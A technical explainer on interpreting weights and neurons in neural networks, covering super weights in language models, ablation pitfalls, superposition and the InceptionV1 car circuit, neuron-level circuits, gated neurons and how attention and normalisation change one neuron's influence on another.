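Losing the super activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the super activation by hand, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, which they count as recovering about 42% of the lost quality. That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tasks, their table lists exactly the same score for the repaired model as for the original, to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity on C4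 also remained high after the repair, at 476.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) later explained how the spike arises. The hidden neurons in these models are gated units, which multiply two weighted sums. In Llama 2 7B, the two lists of weights point in nearly the same direction for the units that produce the spikes. Multiplying the sums is then almost like squaring one of them, so an input ten times as large gives an output about a hundred times as large. The spike appears mainly on the first token of the text, and over 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produce one there. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers cancel the spike by adding a similar value with the opposite sign.

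Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that the approximation behind the squaring account holds in only one of the six models they checked. They traced the spikes to a single entry in the layer's input, which is entry 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. On the first token of one random sequence, that entry was 8.8, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the layer random numbers, giving entry 894 the largest value produced the spikes, but giving it to entry 0 or entry 1742 did not.

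One hidden neuron, number 1417, accounts for nearly all of this response. A year earlier, Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, had used Yu's method to find four super weights in the same model, all of them outgoing weights of neuron 1417. The two groups found the same neuron in different ways, one by analysing the incoming weights and the other by looking for spikes.

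### Do all language models have super weights?

Subramanian and colleagues removed the published super weights from five models, and all five collapsed. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, removing the two largest weights from the down projections had no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a size of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

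They conclude that the effect doesn't apply to all language models. This goes further than the evidence, because they searched the second group only by size. Llama 3.2 1B was in that group, and its perplexity stayed at 11.96. Yet Su and colleagues used that model's activations to find four weights, and removing them reduced its output to repetitive, uninformative text. The comparison better supports the view that size is the wrong way to look for super weights.

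Some models seem to lack super weights. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Wesel (2025) tested several such models in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. All had activation spikes that pointed to candidate super weights, but only a Qwen3 model stopped writing coherently when the candidates were removed. Some spikes appeared only with the prompt that Yu and colleagues had used as a demonstration. Subramanian and colleagues, by contrast, found nine positions in OLMo-1B that produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples they tried.

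Researchers see a similar contrast when they remove a whole entry of the activations. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that doesn't write strictly from left to right, one entry is unusually large at every position in the text. Removing it makes the model repeat itself endlessly, according to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Removing the largest entry from Llama 3.1 8B causes only a minor drop in accuracy.

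Researchers also disagree about what the removed weights do. Su and colleagues suggest that they help a model recognise where text should end, because the damaged models kept writing until they reached the length limit. But Wesel found that the damaged Qwen3 model often ended its message immediately at ordinary settings, and that the end-of-message marker had become more likely. These findings show that the weights matter but don't establish what they do.

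### When one deletion isn't enough

Deleting weights one at a time can miss important weights that have the same effect as each other. Suppose the neuron with inputs P, Q and R has a fourth input that is identical to Q and has the same weight. Its pre-activation in the second example is now 6 − 20 − 20 = −34. Deleting either of the two inhibitory weights raises it only to −14, so the neuron stays off and each weight has an ablation effect of zero. Deleting both raises the loss by 18.

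The effects of two deletions can also partly cancel. With the original three inputs, deleting Q alone raises the loss by 18, but deleting both P and Q raises it by only 4.5, because P switches the neuron on when Q is absent. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a successor to Optimal Brain Damage, criticises the earlier method for ignoring such interactions. Testing every interaction directly is impractical in a large model, because seven billion weights form about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs and far more groups of three.

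Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while setting the activations of selected neurons to zero. With one neuron off, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74%. With two off, "Paris" was still its first choice, at 46%. With three off, the probability fell to 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. Someone who tested only the first neuron would have greatly underestimated the combined effect of all three.

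### Compensation by later layers

A backup may also become active only after the deletion. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 and adds 5 to the output. A later neuron, B, computes ReLU(5 − A) and adds the result to the same output. B is zero when A is 5. If we set A to zero, B adds 5 instead, so the output doesn't change. A's ablation effect is zero even though A had produced the whole output. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. To measure A's direct effect, an experimenter can hold B at its original value of zero while deleting A. The output then falls from 5 to 0.

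Normalisation can change the other contributions even without a backup neuron. If a layer receives the values 7 and 1, their root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm turns them into 1.4 and 0.2. Removing the 7 lowers the root mean square to about 0.71, so the remaining value becomes about 1.4, and its contribution to every later neuron that receives it is about seven times as large. Depending on the signs of the weights, this can offset part of the deletion's effect or add to it.

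### Why zero may be the wrong replacement

Setting a value to zero can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on every input. It carries no information about the input, but later neurons can use it as a bias. Setting the activation to zero could ruin the network, whereas setting it to its average of 10 changes nothing.

Super activations work somewhat like this. They are nearly the same for every prompt, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the resulting activations as "implicit parameters" of the model. Removing a super weight may therefore cause a collapse partly because later layers depend on a constant, rather than because the connection carries vital information about the text.

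The size of an ablation effect also depends on the test. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by about 4,400, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%. The model only had to rank the right answer above three others, which it could often do even when it could no longer write. Su and colleagues found the opposite pattern in DeepSeek-R1, where removing ten experts raised perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2 but lowered the score on a set of mathematics problems from 98% to 4%.

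Even if removing a weight has a large effect on every test, the result applies only to that trained network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several seven-billion-parameter models from scratch. With the usual design, the largest activation reached 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. When they changed where the model applies normalisation, the largest activation was 92 and the perplexity was 10.0. A model can therefore predict text just as well without ever developing such large activations, even though a model trained with them may collapse when they are removed.

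## A car detector connected to dog detectors

Deleting a weight can show that a connection matters, but explaining what the connection does also requires knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. Researchers were able to work this out for InceptionV1's curve detectors. Deeper in the same network, Olah and colleagues followed the weights out of a car detector to neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network stores unrelated things in the same neurons, which would make many of its weights hard to interpret. In 2026 one of them decided that they had misunderstood the circuit, and researchers are now arguing about whether the neurons of language models have clear meanings too.

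### A car stored among dogs

The car detector is in mixed4c, a layer past the middle of InceptionV1. It responds to windows in the upper part of the area it covers and to wheels in the lower part.

The car detector's outgoing weights spread across neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to do other jobs, especially detecting dogs, instead of feeding another car detector. InceptionV1 has many dog detectors because it has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog.

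The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them again, so these polysemantic neurons did not come from a failure to tell the two apart. Olah and colleagues therefore thought the mixing was useful. They called it superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons. Cars would then need no neuron of their own in that layer, which would leave more neurons for other tasks.

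A toy version shows how this could work. Take four neurons, each of which outputs 1 when its own dog feature is present. The car detector has a weight of 0.5 to all four. In the layer after that, one neuron reads the car and four others read the dog features:

> car reader = ReLU(0.5 × (N₁ + N₂ + N₃ + N₄) − 0.5)
>
> reader for dog feature i = ReLU(Nᵢ − 0.5)

| In the image | N₁ to N₄ | Car reader | Reader for dog feature 1 |
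|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog feature 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A car and dog feature 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog features 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Four neurons carry five features, and the readers recover a feature correctly as long as it is the only one present. When a car and a dog appear together, both readings are twice as high as they should be. Two dog features together produce a false car reading.

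These errors shrink when the car is spread over more neurons. With 100 neurons and a weight of 0.1 to each, a single dog feature adds only 0.1 to the car reader's input instead of 0.5. Olah and colleagues explain that although a layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

### One weight for 25 pairings

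Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret because a neuron sends the same kind of signal whichever input activated it. Suppose neuron A outputs 1 for cats and also for cars, and has a weight of 1 to a vehicle detector. A second neuron outputs 1 for cats only and has a weight of −1 to the same detector. A car adds 1 to the vehicle detector's pre-activation, while a cat adds 1 − 1 = 0. Someone who saw only A's weight couldn't tell that it helps the detector respond to cars but that another weight has to cancel its effect for cats.

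If the later neuron is polysemantic too, and each neuron has five meanings, there are 25 pairings of a cause with an effect that could explain the weight. Training might have produced the weight because of one pairing, with the other 24 harmless because those things rarely occur together. The weight might also be a compromise between several pairings. To find out, a researcher would have to run the network on images and see which pairings occur and what the later neuron's other inputs contribute each time.

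Researchers often took polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, but the two can come apart. A research note titled *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways in which neurons can end up with several meanings. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. Take two neurons whose activations can be negative, where A and B are the strengths of two features:

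> N₁ = A + B
>
> N₂ = A − B

Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the two neurons represent only two features, and (N₁ + N₂) / 2 equals A, with no interference from B. The other ways involve features that a network represents nonlinearly, and representations that it composes without separate features.

For a time, the usual remedy was to replace the neurons with other units. Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find InceptionV1's missing curve detectors and to split some of its polysemantic neurons into units with fewer meanings each. The new units are easier to label, but the network didn't learn the weights between them, so researchers have to calculate those from the weights of the original network and the autoencoder.

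### Nothing reads the combination

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the car circuit with Olah in 2019 and helped write *Zoom In*. In October 2026, Cammarata rejected the 2020 explanation of the circuit, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that "nothing reads that combination". In the toy version, this means that the four neurons exist but the car reader doesn't. Without a reader, there is no reason to say that the network has stored a car in them for later use.

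According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article on the essay, Cammarata's team used automated agents to trace slopes through the circuit and delete parts of it. They concluded that the dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. This can be true of a car or a dog, and later neurons for both use the information.

A later neuron can use the fact that an object faces the camera without detecting, from the joint pattern of several neurons, that the object is a car. The superposition account requires that detection, so this use alone does not show that anything reads out the car.

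The researchers had labelled these neurons partly by generating the images that activated them most strongly. InceptionV1's training photographs include far more dogs than cars, and according to 高, the procedure tended to get stuck on images of dogs. The team's newer method generates images that activate the network more like real photographs do. They looked at what lowers a neuron's pre-activation as well as what raises it.

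Cammarata's team used the same methods to re-examine the best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They now think it detects V shapes, although Olah and colleagues had specifically denied that it detects something cats and cars have in common. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the V-shaped jets from a fireboat, while round objects lower its activation. The flames and jets are the most persuasive examples because they are neither cats nor cars. The explanation fits cat legs less obviously. Drawn V shapes, without fur or headlights, would be a stricter test, like the drawn curves used to test the curve detectors.

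### The weights and the story about them

Nobody disputes that the car detector had large weights to those neurons in 2020, and it still does. The label on the receiving neurons, which was based mainly on images, has since changed, and so has the purpose the researchers gave to the connection.

The purpose of the weights out of the car detector depends on how later neurons use the result. If we delete the car reader from the toy version, the four weights of 0.5 stay the same and a car still activates all four neurons, but this is no longer a way of storing cars. The two versions can't be told apart from the weights between the car detector and the next layer alone. Testing the storage explanation also requires checking the outgoing weights of the dog neurons to see whether any later neuron combines their activations to recover the car.

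The new explanation, "faces the camera", is also a label, and it has to fit images that the team didn't use to choose it. Cammarata presents the essay as informal and its main claim as a working hypothesis.

The essay's other evidence comes from retraining the model. In the original InceptionV1, Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. With architectural changes that help deep layers learn, but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable.

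According to Cammarata, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version has a separate neuron for each. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, the neurons in the smallest versions should instead mix unrelated things the most.

Olah and Cammarata found the circuit in a different network, so the readable neurons in these networks don't establish what the original neurons do. When Cammarata retrained the original design, the deep layers were still messy. The essay argues that even the neurons in those layers aren't arbitrary mixtures, because each one began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things during training. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then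 "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Such a neuron still has several causes and only one outgoing weight to each later neuron. This is a problem when the causes should have different effects. "diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing, so one weight from their shared neuron to a neuron about home repairs could work for both. Plain "iy", as in "Miyazaki", would need a different weight. Related meanings reduce the problem of the 25 pairings but don't always remove it.

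The car circuit was the only example of its kind that Olah and colleagues published. Cammarata never saw another and knows of nobody who has published one. This undermines the circuit as evidence for superposition, but it doesn't rule out superposition in other networks or elsewhere in this one.

### Small circuits of neurons in language models

Language models had seemed even less promising than image models. Anthropic (2022) reported that their neurons rarely corresponded to clean features, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that a neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". That year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

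The neurons here are the hidden neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many of them Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Some sentences are harder, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer noun, "managers".

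They scored each neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. The score is an attribution:

> attribution = (activation on one sentence − activation on the other) × local slope

The slope is how much the model's preference for the correct verb changes with the neuron's activation. To calculate it, they replaced each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on that sentence. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Two numbers describe the result, where the preference is the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms:

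> faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (full preference − preference with nothing)
>
> completeness = (preference without the circuit − preference with nothing) / (full preference − preference with nothing)

"With nothing" means every neuron is at its average. If the preference is 5 with the full model, 4.8 with the circuit alone, 1.2 without the circuit, and 1 with nothing, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95 and completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. Ideally, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0.

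About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, and sparse autoencoders did no better with the same number of units. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used a feed-forward layer's output entries instead of its hidden neurons. Each output entry is a sum over all the hidden neurons, and circuits made of these entries were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues think hidden neurons work better because the activation function acts on each one separately.

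The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily have one meaning each. A neuron could help with verb agreement and also do something unrelated in the text of a recipe. The experiment also held the other neurons at their averages, so any constant contribution from them remained. The attributions describe particular sentences, unlike weights, which are the same for every sentence.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

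In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied the whole range of a neuron's behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They began by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect on the rest of the network came from its strongest activations, roughly the top 3% and, for negative activations, the bottom 3%.

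For each neuron, they then traced which earlier neurons drove it in different passages and which later neurons used its output. They grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal effect. For example, one neuron mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

To check the labels, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether a model could predict the neuron's behaviour from it:

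- Given a passage, the model could tell whether the neuron would fire with 95% accuracy, against random text.
- Deleting a neuron damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair.
- The agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

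The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. The label "Colorado" could pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado's weather, since few random passages mention Colorado. The simulation is a harder test because it uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

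Cammarata gives rougher figures for an older model, Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on the cutoff below which weak activations are ignored. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

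If the 90% figure is accurate and the poles are spread evenly, about 81% of pairings are between two poles that each have one main job. The same calculation for InceptionV1 as a whole gave about 9%, using the labels available in 2020.

### What a neuron adds

All these labels depend at least partly on what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focused on what a neuron contributes once it has fired. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme. A hidden neuron has a fixed list of outgoing weights, and it always adds that list, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

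In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

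Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also find that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. This doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because many different inputs can activate a neuron that has a single effect, as with the John neuron.

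*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion post, uses neurons to steer a model and to detect harmful text. Adding a neuron's outgoing weights to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which supports the idea that the list of weights has a stable meaning of its own. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

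Facts are harder to trace to single neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented related concepts. So each connection in such a circuit might be understandable even if no single connection accounts for the answer.

### More neurons per token in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from a single model. The study tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on every token.

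In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, the share of neurons that the model needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
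| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's own figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Its model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts chosen for each token. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert intact. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. By ranking all the active neurons together, inneratom-ai could keep just 12% and stay within the same loss.

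Another check suggests that an expert's neurons can look selective because the expert receives only selected tokens. In two other mixtures of experts, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

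The counts of 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model and 200 in the verb circuit come from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. Arora and colleagues measured one choice between two verb forms and held the remaining neurons at their averages. inneratom-ai required good predictions of every token in general text and set the remaining neurons to zero. A larger model could also need more neurons because it uses more details, each with its own neuron, so the larger count doesn't show that each neuron has several functions. But even with clear labels, nobody could explain such a prediction by going through the connections one at a time, because 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

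### Labels that depend on the text

Both kinds of result also depend on which text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

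This objection concerns the scope of the results, and the post reports no experiment in which the labels fail. But the objection matters for interpreting weights because they apply to every input, including unusual ones. If a neuron fires for Colorado in ordinary text and for something else in an attack on the model, the same outgoing weights carry both signals, and a label based on ordinary text would explain only the first.

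### Reading a connection between two labelled neurons

A connection's sending neuron should be labeled by what its activation contributes, and the receiving neuron by what drives it. If we labeled the John neuron "password tools and Gospels", based on its inputs alone, a strong connection from it to a later neuron about first names would make no sense.

Whether a weight promotes or suppresses an output also depends on the sign of the activation. The neurons in these models are gated units, so they can have negative activations, and the John neuron fires in the negative direction. If its outgoing weight towards "John" is −0.3 and its activation is −4, it contributes +1.2. Someone who saw only the weight would think the neuron suppresses "John". Even when a neuron's positive and negative activations each have one clear function, both pass through the same outgoing weights, with opposite effects.

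Even when neurons are clear and have the right labels and signs, that may not be enough to read a weight as one neuron's influence on the next. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream, which every layer has to share. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic, but they list the shared stream as a separate obstacle that would remain even with perfect units.

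Neurons in different feed-forward layers have only a virtual weight between them. If the first neuron writes (1, 0.2) to a stream with two entries and the second reads it with (0, 1), the virtual weight is 1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. This weight could be nonzero because what the first neuron does is relevant to the second, or only because too many neurons share the stream for all their directions to be orthogonal.

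## Gates and attention in language models

No fixed number describes how strongly one neuron in a language model influences another, because gates, attention and normalisation can all change the size of the influence from one input to the next. Gates and attention can also reverse its sign. If transformers only added up weighted sums, the virtual weight between two neurons would give the earlier neuron's direct influence on the later one for every input. Researchers can still calculate the influence for a particular prompt.

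### Writing to the stream and reading from it

A transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each token. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

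Call a feed-forward neuron's list of outgoing weights its writing vector, w. With an activation of a, the neuron adds a × w to the stream. A later neuron has a reading vector, r, and takes the weighted sum r · x, where x is the stream and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The stream is itself a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so the earlier neuron's part of r · x is:

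> r · (a × w) = a × (r · w)

The number r · w is the virtual weight. For example, a neuron that writes (2, 0, 1) has a virtual weight of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 to a later neuron that reads with (1, 3, −1). When the first neuron's activation is 4, it adds (8, 0, 4) to the stream and 8 + 0 − 4 = 4 to the later neuron's sum.

Virtual weights are easiest to interpret in a model with no layers. Such a model scores every possible next token directly from the current token's embedding, so a single virtual weight connects each pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best values for these weights approximate the logarithm of the probability that one token follows another. Larger transformers also have this direct route, with weights that are the same in every text, and it often seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

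### A neuron with a gate

A gated neuron has two reading vectors, g for the gate and u for the value. Its activation is:

> h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies a number z by its sigmoid. The result is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28. Let G be the gate sum, g · x, and U the value sum, u · x. When G is large and positive, the gate is open and h is roughly G × U. When G is large and negative, the gate is almost closed and h is close to zero.

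An earlier neuron that writes w now has two virtual weights to the gated neuron, g · w and u · w. A small rise in the earlier neuron's activation changes both sums, so the product rule of calculus gives the local slope:

> local slope = SiLU′(G) × U × (g · w) + SiLU(G) × (u · w)

SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. The virtual weights are fixed, but the numbers that multiply them depend on G and U, and therefore on everything else in the stream. The table shows the result for virtual weights of 1 to the gate and 0.5 to the value.

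| Gate sum G | Value sum U | Activation h | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | 4.15 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −2.39 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.22 | −0.19 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Both virtual weights are positive throughout. With the gate open, the earlier neuron raises h when U is 3 and lowers it when U is −3. Lowering h can increase the later neuron's effect on the stream, as when h falls from −5.28 to −5.5, so "excites" and "inhibits" don't describe this well.

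Earlier neurons influence h largely in pairs. Suppose neuron P feeds only the gate and neuron Q feeds only the value, both with a virtual weight of 1, and nothing else contributes. If P's activation is 5, h is zero when Q is off, about 10 when Q's activation is 2, and about −10 when it is −2. Q therefore determines whether P raises h, lowers it or has no effect.

The John neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied promotes "John" through negative activations. Its gate is open only when its value sum is negative.

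An earlier neuron can therefore promote "John" by making the value sum more negative, which needs a negative virtual weight, or by opening the gate further while the value sum is negative, which needs a positive one.

Shone and Dunlap call this kind of neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Its weights fix the vector it can add, and the text determines how much of that vector it adds and with which sign.

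### Sorting gated neurons by their weights

Weights can still show whether a neuron tends to strengthen or weaken what it detects. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compare each neuron's writing vector with its two reading vectors. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They count two vectors as similar if the value is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

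| Writing vector compared with value vector | Along the gate vector's line | Not along the gate vector's line |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron that detects "review" as a likely next word writes more of "review" to the stream, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens "review" only if its gate detects something else, such as a context that calls for a verb. The sign of the similarity with the gate vector doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both the value and writing vectors doesn't change the neuron's behaviour.

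Gerstner and Schütze applied this to 12 models and found a broadly consistent pattern. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last few layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they read, and the share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons.

In most neurons the gate and value vectors are nearly perpendicular, but both can still help detect the same thing. For example, if the gate vector is (1, 0), the value vector is (0, 1) and the direction for some word is (1, 1), that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both vectors. The neuron then has a strong positive activation only when both sums are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It helps the neuron detect the word more precisely, but it also means that a large virtual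 weight to only one of the sums may have little effect on the activation.

A neuron's effect depends on context as well as its classification. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron whose writing vector points away from "again". In some texts its activation is strongly positive and it suppresses "again", often where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". But after a word like "once", where "again" is plausible, the gate sum can be slightly negative while the value sum is positive. SiLU's output is then slightly negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "again".

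For example, suppose the value sum is 4 and the weight towards "again" is −0.5. A gate sum of 1 gives an activation of 2.92 and a contribution of −1.46, while a gate sum of −1 gives an activation of −1.08 and a contribution of +0.54.

Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that for these case studies they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers. The studies show that a neuron can act against its class, but not how often this happens.

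### Connections between tokens

A feed-forward neuron reads only the stream of its own token. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, several of which work side by side in each attention layer. For the current token, a head gives each token so far, including the current one, a share of its attention. The shares add up to 1. It then reads from those tokens' streams in proportion to the shares and writes the result to the current token's stream:

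> head's output at token i = sum over tokens j of Aᵢⱼ × M xⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, xⱼ is the stream of token j, and M is a fixed matrix. The shares come from another fixed matrix, K, which scores each pair of streams:

> score = xᵢ · K xⱼ
>
> Aᵢⱼ = e^score / (sum of e^score over all the available tokens)

Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable. M determines what information the head moves if it attends to a token, and the attention pattern determines which tokens the information comes from and how much is moved from each.

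Now take a neuron at token j with activation a and writing vector w, and a later neuron at token i with reading vector r. Leaving out normalisation, one head carries this contribution from the first to the second:

> contribution = a × Aᵢⱼ × (r · M w)

The last factor is a kind of virtual weight, but the head multiplies it by a share of attention that the model recalculates for every text. If the factor is 2 and the activation is 4, the contribution is 7.2 when the share is 0.9 and 0.08 when the share is 0.01.

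Text unrelated to either neuron can change a token's share of attention. If only two tokens are available, with scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 3 reduces this to 47%, which nearly halves one neuron's contribution to the next even though both neurons and all the weights stay the same.

One head can't reverse the sign of its own fixed factor, because shares of attention are never negative, but several heads together can reverse the sign of their combined strength. Suppose one head has a factor of 2 and another −3. If the first gives token j 90% of its attention and the second gives it 10%, the combined strength is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. If the shares are swapped, it is 0.2 − 2.7 = −2.5. The same earlier neuron can therefore excite a later neuron in one text and inhibit it in another.

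A neuron can also affect the attention scores, because they are calculated from residual streams that include its output. It might make a head attend to a token and so bring in information that another neuron put there. The contribution formula leaves out this kind of influence.

### Dividing by the size of the stream

Before a layer reads the stream, RMSNorm divides every entry by the stream's root mean square, N. Once the fixed gains are folded into the weights, the contribution within one token is:

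> contribution = a × (r · w) / N

N depends on the token, the layer and the text. An activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 1 give a contribution of 2 if N is 2, but only 0.5 if N is 8.

The difference tends to matter more between layers that are far apart. In many models the stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, according to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which cites earlier work and a model of their own. An early neuron's output therefore makes up a shrinking share of the stream unless later layers amplify it. A virtual weight between layers 2 and 30 may be as large as one between layers 2 and 3 but have far less effect.

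Normalisation also lets an earlier neuron influence a later one when the virtual weight between them is zero. If the earlier neuron writes a large value to one entry, N rises and every other entry shrinks, which weakens the later neuron's input even if it doesn't read that entry.

### Tracing a single prompt

One way to handle this is to explain the model one prompt at a time, without seeking a number that holds for every input. Ameisen and colleagues run a model on a prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers that normalisation divided by, and then hold them fixed. The routes through the residual stream and the attention heads are then linear, because they involve only addition and multiplication by known numbers.

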